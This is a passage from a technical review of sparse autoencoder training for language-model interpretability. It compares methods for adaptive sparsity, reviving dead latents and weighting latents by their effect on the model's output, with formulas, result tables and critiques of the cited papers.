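where $s$ controls how sharply the budget rises. Yao and colleagues set the limits to 20 and 320, so a passage halfway up the scale gets 170 active latents. They trained the SAE with the probe fixed, then fine-tuned both together, with a penalty to keep the probe near its original weights.

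In tests with 16,384 latents on models of up to 14 billion parameters, AdaptiveK had a lower reconstruction error than seven other types of SAE, including BatchTopK, at comparable sparsity. But the probe's predictions were rough, and on the smallest model their correlation with the ratings was 0.72. The SAEs trained on only 250,000 activations, one from the end of each passage, which is far too few to learn rare features. A whole passage's rating is a poor guide to the difficulty of a single token, since even a difficult passage contains many words like "the". Yao and colleagues report that the method can also work token by token.

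The rating is GPT-4.1-mini's estimate of a text's complexity, which may not match how many features the model under study represents. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) avoid outside ratings in *SoftSAE* by training a small network to predict $k$ from the activation. They criticise BatchTopK because a token's high scores may come from redundant latents, in which case it needs fewer slots than it gets.

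A TopK SAE either keeps a latent or drops it, so the reconstruction error gives no gradient for $k$. During most of training, SoftSAE therefore multiplies each latent's strength by a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to the predicted $k$. Another term in the loss penalises the predictor if the average $k$ exceeds a target, so it learns to assign more latents to the tokens where they reduce the error most. However, the SAE can still pass information through latents whose weights are so small that they barely count towards $k$. Stępień and colleagues prevent this by freezing the predictor near the end and finishing training with ordinary TopK.

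The predictor's hidden layer has as many units as the SAE has latents, which increases the number of weights by roughly half. Both methods still apply one cutoff to all the latents on a token, so they can correct a budget that is wrong for the token as a whole, but not one that is too high for some of its latents and too low for others.

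## Putting unused latents back to work

Most rules for choosing the active latents can leave some latents inactive on every token. A latent learns only from tokens on which it fires, so ordinary training can't reactivate them unless something else changes.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a latent to die. Its score can be negative on every token, so the ReLU always sets it to zero, or it can be positive on some tokens but never among the $k$ largest.

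Many latents are already dead before training starts. Let $\mu$ be the average activation and $w_i$ the latent's encoder direction. With the offsets at zero, the latent's score is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first term is the same for every token. If one dimension of the activation is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1, a weight of −0.01 on that dimension lowers every score by about 10, so the latent never fires, while a weight of +0.01 makes it fire on every token.

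Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance with $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. They derive that a fraction $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ of latents should score negative on all of 100,000 sampled tokens, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under TopK, the fraction that are never selected is about $\Phi(t - 4.26/\gamma)$, where $t$ depends on the share of latents that can be active. AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, has a $\gamma$ of about 15. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the first formula gives 39% and the second gives 98%. Simon and colleagues measured 98% of latents dead at the start of training.

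Subtracting the average activation from the data first brought that figure below 5%. Language models are easier, and the researchers could train SAEs with no dead latents on every one they tried. Very wide dictionaries are still a problem, however. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of 34 million latents, 65% were dead.

### Resampling

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues addressed dead latents by resampling, which periodically resets them to point toward directions with high reconstruction error. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a recent variant. It counts how often each latent has fired and draws one random input for each latent with a count of zero. It then sets the latent's decoder direction to the SAE's error on that input, scaled to length one. It sets the encoder vector to a tenth of that scaled error and resets the latent's offset to zero.

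The firing count therefore determines which latents to move, and the error on a single input determines each one's new direction. If that input contains several features that no latent represents, the new direction is a mixture of them, and later training has to separate them.

Random draws are also more likely to pick common errors than rare ones. Suppose 1,000 latents are dead and a missing feature occurs once in ten million tokens. The chance that any of the 1,000 draws lands on a token with that feature is about one in 10,000. Drawing inputs in proportion to their reconstruction error improves the odds, but only to about one in 1,000 if this token's error is ten times the average.

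Resampling keeps the number of dead latents down. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, and the baselines generally ended up with no more dead latents than their TopK SAEs.

Another rule starts from the dead latent instead of the error. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) finds the input in the current batch that gives each dead latent its highest score, then adds a loss for reconstructing that input from the latent. This moves the latent toward that input even if other latents already reconstruct it well, so it could easily duplicate one of them.

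### Training dead latents on the error

Gao and colleagues replaced these occasional resets with a continuous training signal called AuxK. During training, they flag a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. For each activation, they compute the ordinary error $e = x - \hat{x}$, take the 512 dead latents with the highest scores, and use only those to reconstruct the error. Calling that reconstruction $\hat{e}$, the full loss is

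$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2,$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. The second term gives dead latents a gradient toward whatever the live ones are missing. It adds about 10% to the cost of training.

Gao and colleagues report that dead latents fell from 90% to 7%, but the 90% comes from a dictionary of 2 million latents on GPT-2 small and the 7% from the much larger one on GPT-4, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They also credit part of the improvement to tied initialisation, which starts each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction.

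*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) compares training with and without the auxiliary loss, using SAEs with 9,216 latents trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model. With 64 active latents, adding the loss cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 (29%) to 38 (0.4%). With 128 active, the number fell from 1,296 (14%) to 184 (2%). These counts are averages over three runs, and the figure of 38 is imprecise, with a 95% interval of ±116 latents.

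AuxK works less well on latents whose scores are always negative. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, it sped up the recovery of latents that had been outscored for slots, but the always-negative ones recovered only as the SAE's bias slowly moved toward the average activation. When $\gamma$ was high, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) identifies one obstacle to recovery, which arises if the auxiliary reconstruction also uses a ReLU. A latent with a negative score then contributes nothing to the reconstruction and again gets no gradient. A "leaky" ReLU, which lets a small negative value through, restored the gradient in an artificial test. Subtracting the average activation seems the simpler fix when a large average is the cause.

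The 10-million-token window creates a different problem for rare features. A latent that correctly represents a feature occurring once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in any given window, so AuxK will usually treat it as dead and train it on errors from unrelated tokens. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, the chance of not firing is 37%. Gao and colleagues note that one firing per 10 million tokens is in some sense the minimum frequency for a latent under this rule, though the small $\alpha$ may allow lower ones. A longer window would protect rarer latents, but AuxK would also take longer to start retraining useless ones.

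AuxK doesn't always revive dead latents, even on artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, BatchTopK SAEs trained with the auxiliary loss had more dead latents when the active budget was as low as 15. Many of these latents still fired, but less than once per window. The paper suggests that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions, which a brief push from an auxiliary loss may not fix.

### Target frequencies for groups of latents

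Training can adjust how easily each latent fires, without waiting for any to die. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) do this with group bias adaptation in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They divide the latents into ten equal groups, each with a target firing frequency. The targets decrease by a constant factor from 10% of tokens to 0.1%, so that different groups suit features of different rarity.

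Gradient descent trains the directions on reconstruction error alone, while a separate rule sets each latent's offset $b_i$. Every 50 steps, the rule compares the latent's recent firing frequency $f_i$ with its group's target $p_g$:

$$b_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(b_i - \gamma_-\, r_i,\; -1) & \text{if } f_i > p_g,\\ \min(b_i + \gamma_+\, \bar{r}_g,\; 0) & \text{if } f_i < 10^{-6}.\end{cases}$$

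Here $r_i$ is the latent's highest recent score, $\bar{r}_g$ is the average of these scores over the live latents in its group, and $\gamma_-$ and $\gamma_+$ are small step sizes. A latent that fires too often becomes harder to activate, and one that hardly ever fires becomes easier to activate. The rule lets a revived latent fire on the inputs that already give it relatively high scores, without choosing a feature for it, and the reconstruction loss then trains it on those inputs.

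The "target" is a ceiling, since the rule does nothing to a latent whose frequency is between one in a million and $p_g$. If every latent fired at its target, about 1,600 of the 66,000 latents in Chen and colleagues' SAEs would be active on an average token. Their SAE reconstructed about as well as a TopK SAE with 300 active latents, so most latents probably fired well below their targets. The method is therefore much less rigid than Feature Choice, which gives each latent a fixed quota.

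The lower limit works poorly for very rare features, as does the window in AuxK. Unless the rule measures frequency over many millions of tokens, a latent for a feature that appears once in ten million tokens will usually have a recent frequency of zero. The rule then keeps raising the latent's offset until the latent fires on something else.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. At the same average number of active latents, it reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and better than SAEs with an L1 penalty. They also proved that a version with one group recovers every feature when the data follow their statistical model.

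The latents were more consistent than TopK's across retraining runs with different random starting points, which is some evidence that they reflect real structure in the activations. But the comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (about 200 or 33), ranked by how strongly or selectively they fired. SAEs with an L1 penalty were even more consistent in three of the four comparisons.

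### An adaptive penalty

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead latents to the L1 penalty combined with a simple encoder. When many decoder directions overlap, a small change in the activation can greatly change which latents give the lowest loss, and a single-layer encoder can't reproduce such abrupt changes. They argue that, as a result, training pushes the scores of the affected latents below zero, where the latents no longer get a gradient, which they call feature starvation.

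Their remedy changes the loss to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_i w_i z_i + \lambda_2\sum_i z_i^2, \qquad w_i = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Big(\frac{m_{\text{ref}}}{m_i+\epsilon}\Big)^{\gamma},\,0.01,\,10\right).$$

Here, $m_i$ is a running average of latent $i$'s strength, $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of $m_i$ over the most active 5% of latents, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponent $\gamma$, unrelated to the ratio above, is 0.5 or 1. The clip keeps each weight between 0.01 and 10. The squared term makes the best set of strengths change more smoothly with the activation.

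The paper attributes its results to a larger penalty on highly active latents, which leaves more room for the others, but its formula gives highly active latents a smaller penalty. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a latent four times as active as the reference has a weight of 0.5, while one a hundredth as active has a weight of 10. The paper's theory agrees with the formula, since it relies on large penalties to switch inactive latents off. Training also starts with 4,000 steps of equal weights so that latents that are slow to activate don't die early. If the experiments used this formula, something else must have brought more latents into use.

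The squared term is one possible explanation, because it lowers the penalty when similar latents share a feature. A single latent with strength 2 adds $4\lambda_2$ to the loss, but two similar latents, each with strength 1, together add only $2\lambda_2$. If so, some of the extra live latents would be sharing a feature that one latent could represent.

Whatever the cause, firing was much more evenly spread. Chaudhry and colleagues measure this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(N)}$ are the latents' firing rates in increasing order,

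$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,r_{(i)}}{N\sum_i r_{(i)}} - \frac{N+1}{N}.$$

Four latents that fire equally often have a Gini coefficient of 0. If only one of them fires, the coefficient is 0.75, the maximum for four latents. This maximum approaches 1 as the dictionary gets wider.

On Pythia 70M, with 4,096 latents and about 128 active, the Gini coefficient was 0.903 for TopK and 0.670 for the adaptive method. The most active tenth of latents accounted for 86% of the activation mass with TopK and 48% with the adaptive method. The next table gives dead latents and variance explained in several settings.

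| Model, active latents | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive | Explained, TopK | Explained, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia 70M, about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Pythia 70M, about 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

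The adaptive method makes reconstruction much worse. On Pythia with 128 active latents, the unexplained variance rises by about half, from 9.6% to 14.6%. In the Llama dictionary of 131,072 latents with about 128 active, the method has three times as many live latents as TopK but explains much less of the variance. At the smallest budget on Pythia, it does worse on both measures.

The TopK SAEs in this comparison also had no auxiliary loss or resampling. Chaudhry and colleagues left these out to keep compute equal and to test whether their method works without them. That's reasonable for their purpose, but someone choosing a method would want a comparison with TopK plus AuxK, which adds only about 10% more compute.

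### Faster learning for rare features

A latent can fire now and then and still learn too slowly to be useful. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, address this with a method called BeFOND. Suppose a latent is active on a fraction $\rho$ of tokens, and its decoder direction differs from the best one by $\delta$. Averaged over all tokens, ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ shrinks this difference according to

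$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -\eta\,\rho\,\delta.$$

A latent active on one token in 10,000 then takes 1,000 times as long to correct its direction as one active on one token in 10.

BeFOND divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a parameter changes the probabilities the SAE assigns to the data. For a single latent, the Fisher information for its decoder direction is also proportional to $\rho$, so the two cancel:

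$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -\eta\,\delta.$$

This division is called Fisher preconditioning. Vafaii and colleagues prove that it makes every decoder direction in a whole dictionary converge at the same rate, provided that the SAE's predictions of how often latents fire, alone and together, match the rates in the batch. If the frequencies of 16,384 features follow Zipf's law, ordinary gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long on the slowest direction as on the fastest. Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, partly corrects for this, but in a simplified analysis the ratio is still at least 128.

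This method also uses how often a latent is active as its allocation signal, but it adjusts the speed of learning instead of reassigning latents. It can't make up for missing data.

BeFOND also has no encoder. It estimates the probability that each latent is on and revises these estimates over several steps, lowering a latent's probability when overlapping latents already account for the activation. The paper's analogy is a wet lawn, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so. A one-layer encoder with fixed thresholds generally can't compute such probabilities exactly when directions overlap.

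Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the dictionary has one latent per feature. In the table, recovery measures how well the learned directions match the true ones, and the rare-feature score measures how accurately latents detect the rarest quarter of features. Both have a maximum of 1. "Modified" rows are single runs with extra techniques against dead latents.

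| Method | Recovery | Rare-feature score | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.861 | 0.729 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.812 | 0.585 | 504 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.813 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.952 | 0.3 |

The modified JumpReLU used resampling. The modified BatchTopK reserved a slot for each latent's strongest positive activation in the batch during most of training. Both also had a new learning-rate schedule and a different active budget, so the gains aren't due to revival alone. (Matching Pursuit chooses latents one at a time, each time fitting the error that remains.)

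The researchers trained BeFOND with up to 524,288 latents on 50 million tokens, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At that width, classifiers using a single BeFOND latent averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for the best other SAE trained on the same number of tokens. In a test of changing one attribute of a concept while preserving the rest, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the best other SAE scored 0.748. BeFOND's lead on both measures was larger at this width than at 16,384 latents.

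BeFOND matched the 77.35% classification accuracy of a Gemma Scope SAE after about 6 million tokens, although that SAE had trained on 8 billion. Much of this saving isn't specific to BeFOND, since the best of the other SAEs also reached that accuracy within 50 million tokens.

The language-model tests also provide little evidence about rare features. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about five times in the training data, and the classification tasks don't focus on rare concepts. The evidence for better coverage of rare features therefore comes from the artificial data, which consist of sums of fixed directions, much as BeFOND assumes. BeFOND is also slower to run, since it used ten rounds of inference per activation in these tests, while an ordinary SAE needs one pass.

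### Whether an even spread is a good one

Even a perfect dictionary, with exactly one latent per feature, would have very unequal firing rates because features differ enormously in frequency. Yet all these methods treat a latent that rarely fires as a problem. With 4,096 features and an average of 128 present per token, as in the Pythia comparison, a perfect dictionary would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.68 if feature frequencies followed Zipf's law, except that none could exceed 100%. If frequencies instead fell as the 1.5th power of rank, it would be about 0.86. The adaptive method's 0.670 is close to the first value and TopK's 0.903 is nearer the second, so we can't judge whether either is good without knowing how common the features are.

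A low count of dead latents is just as ambiguous. In a smaller test by Vafaii and colleagues, with 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, SAEs with an L1 penalty had no dead latents and a recovery score of 0.60, while BatchTopK SAEs had about 45 dead latents and scored 0.73. They also tested two versions of BeFOND with only 256 dimensions, which makes the features overlap more. The version in which overlapping latents could only make one another more likely to fire used almost all 4,096 latents but scored 0.28. The version in which they could only suppress one another scored 0.69.

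Some of the added activity in Chaudhry and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries may be redundant too. With about 32 active latents, they report a 90th-percentile cosine similarity between decoder directions of 0.63 for the adaptive method and 0.33 for TopK, so the adaptive method's directions overlap more. They count this as an improvement, but on Llama, where the adaptive method's directions overlap less, they count the lower overlap as an improvement.

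A live latent that has learned noise is worse than a dead one, because besides wasting computation it takes active slots from other latents and wastes the time of anyone reading the dictionary. Reviving dead latents is still worthwhile when they learn real features. Simon and colleagues found that on ESM3, a protein model whose SAEs often have many dead latents, an SAE trained on centred activations recovered more known biological concepts than one trained on uncentred activations with four times as many latents.

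## Favouring features that affect the model's output

The methods for reviving latents rely on firing frequency or reconstruction error, and neither depends on whether the model uses a feature. Squared error depends only on the length of the error, but a small component of an activation can affect the model's predictions much more than a large one.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random vectors to activations in GPT-2 and measured the change in next-token loss. The change correlated only weakly with a vector's length and could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. The gradient estimate $|g \cdot \delta|$ was a better predictor, particularly in later layers and for small vectors.

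Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, give an example of how this can waste latents. In an ordinary SAE for layer 10 of GPT-2 small, they found 593 latents that pointed partly away from the direction along which activations vary most. That direction mainly separates the first token of a text from the rest, and the model hardly uses it on the other tokens. When the researchers replaced each token's component along it with one from a different text, the KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variance. An SAE they trained partly on the model's predictions had just two latents in this group. The ordinary SAE had about 33,000 live latents, so nearly 2% of them seem to have helped reconstruct a direction that barely affects the model's output.

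### Adding importance to the allocation model

In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, each feature's loss counts in proportion to its frequency $p_i$. The version below also gives each feature a weight for importance. It is an extension of their model, not a result from their paper. Let $w_i$ be the harm to the model's predictions per unit of loss on feature $i$. The best allocation then minimises

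$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Since $w_i$ and $p_i$ appear only as a product, the earlier derivation still works with $w_i p_i$ in place of $p_i$:

$$n_i \propto (w_i\,p_i)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

A feature with a weight of 100 therefore gets as many latents as it would if it were 100 times as frequent. The table uses the earlier example of 100 latents and three features with $\beta = 1$, changing only the weight of the rarest feature.

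| Weight of the rarest feature | Frequency 0.1 | Frequency 0.01 | Frequency 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| 100 | 43 | 14 | 43 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 24 | 0.75 |

With a weight of 100, the rarest feature gets as many latents as the most common one. With a weight of 0.01, the rarest feature gets less than one latent, which in practice may mean none.

KL divergence gives one way to calculate such weights. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses the approximation

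$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small change to the activation and $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in each direction. The approximation was accurate for small changes. Across 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, the measured divergence ranged from 0.95 to 1.22 times the prediction, with a median of 1.00.

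The weight of a feature with direction $d_i$ can be $d_i^\top G\,d_i$. Suppose an activation contains two orthogonal features, one with strength 3 and weight 0.01, and the other with strength 1 and weight 1. Leaving out the stronger feature adds 9 to the squared error, while leaving out the weaker one adds 1. But the resulting KL divergences are about 0.045 and 0.5, so leaving out the weaker feature does about eleven times as much harm to the predictions.

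This still simplifies real activations. $G$ differs from token to token, so $w_i$ has to be an average over the tokens where the feature is present. Errors on different features can also affect the same prediction, in which case their effects don't simply add up.

A weight also can't make up for missing data, because however important a feature is, an SAE can't learn its direction from text that doesn't contain it.

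### Choosing active latents by gradient

Olmo and colleagues' method, the gradient SAE or g-SAE, keeps the squared-error loss but changes how latents compete for active slots. Let $a_i$ be latent $i$'s score, $d_i$ its decoder direction, and $g$ the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation. Ordinary TopK keeps the $k$ latents with the largest $a_i$. A gradient SAE keeps the $k$ with the largest

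$$a_i + c\,a_i\,|g \cdot d_i|,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The second term is proportional to the size of the latent's attribution, the estimated change in loss from removing it. The absolute value means that latents which raise the loss count as much as latents which lower it.

Olmo and colleagues set $c$ to 100,000. In their SAEs, $|g \cdot d_i|$ averaged only around 0.00002 to 0.00003, so the second term is typically two to three times the first. Performance fell when they made $c$ too large.

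Suppose two latents compete for one slot. The first has a score of 3 and a $|g \cdot d_i|$ of 0.000005, so its total is $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$. The second has a score of 1.5 and a $|g \cdot d_i|$ of 0.00004, so its total is $1.5 + 6 = 7.5$, and it gets the slot. It still fires with its original strength of 1.5, because the gradient affects only the selection.

This affects allocation because latents in influential directions fill more slots and so get more training. The training loss is unchanged, however. If the two directions are orthogonal and have length one, firing the weaker latent leaves a squared error of 9, while firing the stronger one would leave 2.25. The reconstruction loss may then push the selected latent's direction towards the large missing component, much as a low active budget mixes features.

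Olmo and colleagues tested gradient SAEs mostly on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 15,360 latents and about 14 million training tokens. At $k = 32$, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK, a difference of about 1,400 latents. The gap was similar at $k = 10$ (71% against 81%) and $k = 64$ (19% against 26%). But a latent counted as dead after only five batches without firing, so many latents for rare features would be counted as dead.

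Gradient SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs and slightly lower loss added. Their loss added was also lower than that of TopK SAEs in larger versions of GPT-2.

The clearest difference was in steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to change its output. On average, steering raised the probability of the tokens that a direction most promotes over five times as much for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, with less effect on unrelated tokens. The most effective latents were about equally strong in both kinds of SAE, so gradient SAEs had a higher average because fewer of their latents had little effect. In an example with a latent for AI, however, most of the added probability went to tokens outside the ten that the direction promoted most.

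Three people rated 384 latents without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. They found gradient SAEs and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable.

If importance affects allocation, influential directions should get more latents. To test this, Olmo and colleagues grouped latents by crowding (how similar each was to its nearest neighbour in the dictionary) and measured how strongly the loss responds to each latent's direction. In the gradient SAE, the directions of the most crowded latents were 13% more influential than those of latents with average crowding. For TopK, the difference was 2%.

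This is what the weighted rule predicts, but the evidence is weak because each group contained only 30 latents. The extra latents could also be near-duplicates or splits of features that already had a latent. Olmo and colleagues leave open whether the crowding makes feature splitting worse. The typical latent in the gradient SAE was more selective, firing on 0.24% of tokens compared with 0.43% for TopK, but the gradient SAE also had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens.

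### How the next token changes the selection

The gradient $g$ comes from the loss on the token that follows in the text. The activation doesn't depend on that token, so two passages can have the same activation and still get different active latents if different tokens follow them.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9. One latent raises the model's score for "Paris" by 1 per unit of strength and affects no other token's score. The derivative of the loss along this latent is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ if "Paris" comes next and 0.9 if any other token does. The gradient term for this latent is therefore nine times as large when the model's prediction is wrong.

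The gradient measures only the effect of a very small change, so it can miss features that matter a great deal to confident predictions. If the model is certain of the right answer, the gradient is zero and the selection falls back to ordinary TopK, even though removing the latents that led to that answer could change the prediction completely.

The dependence on the next token also complicates using the dictionary. If the texts on which a latent fires have something in common, that similarity could come from their continuations rather than from the activations. When the model is writing a reply, there is no next token yet, so someone monitoring it would have to wait for each token or select latents without the gradient.

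Gradient selection favours latents whose removal would change the loss on the current token, and loss added measures the change in that same loss. Some of the improvement in loss added may therefore come from the selection step's access to the next token instead of a better dictionary. Running the finished dictionary with ordinary TopK would help separate these explanations. The steering results don't have this problem, since they use only the decoder directions.

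Averaging the squared derivative over the model's own predictions would remove the dependence on which token follows. In the example, the average is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$. This average equals $d_i^\top G\,d_i$, the weight based on KL divergence. One backward pass could estimate it for every latent, though noisily, by computing the gradient for a token sampled from the model's predictions.

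Gradients are also harder to obtain in practice, because people usually train SAEs on stored activations without keeping the model available to compute them. A gradient SAE needs part of a forward pass and a backward pass for every text, even after training. Olmo and colleagues found that this made little difference to the compute required on GPT-2, but they didn't test models larger than the GPT-2 family.

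### Training on the model's predictions

Braun and colleagues put the effect on the output into the training loss itself. Their end-to-end SAE passes its reconstruction through the remaining layers of the frozen model and compares the resulting predictions with the original ones. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where $y$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $\hat{y}$ is the distribution that the model produces from the reconstruction. There is no term for reconstructing the activation. Because KL divergence compares whole distributions, it doesn't depend on which token actually follows, and the finished SAE can process an activation without running the rest of the model.

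One objection is that many different activations can lead to the same predictions. An SAE could learn directions that later layers happen to turn into the right output, even if the model normally uses those directions for something else or not at all. People might then interpret a computation that the model doesn't perform.

Braun and colleagues therefore tested a second loss that also compares the activations at every later layer:

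$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\rho}{L - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $l$ is the SAE's layer, $a^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$ without the SAE, and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$ with it. The constant $\rho$ weights this term. Information that no later layer preserves can still be lost from the reconstruction without raising the loss.

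Each SAE had 46,080 latents and was trained on about 410 million tokens. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that increase the model's loss by similar amounts.

| Training loss | Active latents per token | Live latents | Loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

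SAEs trained with either new loss preserved the model's predictions about as well as the ordinary SAE, with roughly half as many active latents or fewer. At the same number of active latents, they increased the model's loss by less than half as much. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary SAE more latents or twice as much data didn't noticeably close the gap.

The objection about other paths was justified for training on KL divergence alone. The reconstructions were much worse than the ordinary SAE's at every later layer, though the final predictions were equally good. At layer 6, the reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original activations. Later layers can still use them because they rescale their inputs first. Two SAEs trained with KL divergence from different random starting points also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many dictionaries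 can produce nearly the same output.

Adding the later-layer term largely fixed both problems. Errors in the later layers became very similar to those of the ordinary SAE, and latents were about as consistent between runs. The latents also appeared no less interpretable when Braun and colleagues had a language model rate them. Among SAEs that increased the model's loss by similar amounts, those trained with the later-layer term were rated higher than ordinary SAEs at layers 2 and 6, and about the same at layer 10. Among SAEs with similar numbers of active latents, there was no clear difference at any of the three layers.

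Braun and colleagues also examined groups in which the two kinds of dictionary had different numbers of latents. In one group at layer 6, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "posted by", while the SAE trained with the later-layer term had broader ones. In another, the ordinary SAE had 67 latents for points where a new idea begins, such as before "However" or "Finally", and the other SAE had three. But in a similar-looking neighbouring group, the ordinary SAE had eight and the other had 19. In a group for document boundaries and line breaks, the ordinary SAE had only two latents, while the other had 48. Training on predictions can therefore split features too, though not always the same ones.

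Braun and colleagues count having fewer live latents as an advantage because it reduces the computation needed by any method that uses the latents, but it isn't necessarily a better use of the dictionary. All three SAEs started with 46,080 latents, and the one with 15,000 live latents left about 31,000 unused. It represented the features that matter to the output more compactly, but didn't use the latents it saved for additional features. Braun and colleagues didn't use resampling, which might have brought some of them into use. They also counted a latent as live only if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens, so the latents counted as unused could include some for rare features.

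The number of live latents also depends on the comparison. Among SAEs with about 40 active latents per token, the one trained on KL divergence alone had 25,000 live latents and the ordinary SAE had 21,000. Olmo and colleagues found the same pattern with TopK, where end-to-end SAEs had the fewest dead latents at most budgets, including $k = 32$, where 29% were dead. However, their raters found these SAEs slightly less interpretable, and their latents worked less well for steering.

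### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute, partly because the model has to process whole passages with the reconstructions in place. It also prevents researchers from shuffling activations from many texts, which improves ordinary training, and from reusing stored activations to train several SAEs.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, avoids most of this cost by training with squared error first and adding KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss in this stage is

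$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}},$$

with $\alpha$ recalculated for each batch. For example, if the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 400. Both terms are then 200, and the total stays at 200, so existing settings such as the sparsity penalty still suit it. The gradient calculation has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant, because otherwise the second term would just be a copy of the first.

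This short stage reduced the added loss by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat end-to-end training at $k = 40$, 80 and 160 and took about half as long. At $k = 20$ it did worse and hadn't fully converged.

The model improves quickly, which is a reason to doubt that latents moved to new features. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear only two or three times in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning also uses a low learning rate, which Karvonen gradually reduces to zero in most of the experiments.

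### New features or a shared correction

Karvonen's other experiments suggest that much of the gain comes from correcting an error shared across the whole dictionary. One experiment kept the original SAE weights fixed and trained only a rank-2 adapter, a small addition to the weights. The decoder directions could shift only within a single plane shared by all latents, and the encoder directions only within another shared plane. An adapter this small can't redirect thousands of latents to unrelated features, yet it achieved more than half the gain of full fine-tuning.

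Karvonen also left the SAE unchanged and trained a small linear correction to its output. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, the corrected version is

$$\hat{x} + UV\hat{x},$$

where $U$ and $V$ are small matrices. The same latents fire as before, and no latent changes its encoder direction, but this correction achieved about 60% of the gain. Applying it after full fine-tuning added very little. The two methods therefore seem to correct mostly the same error.

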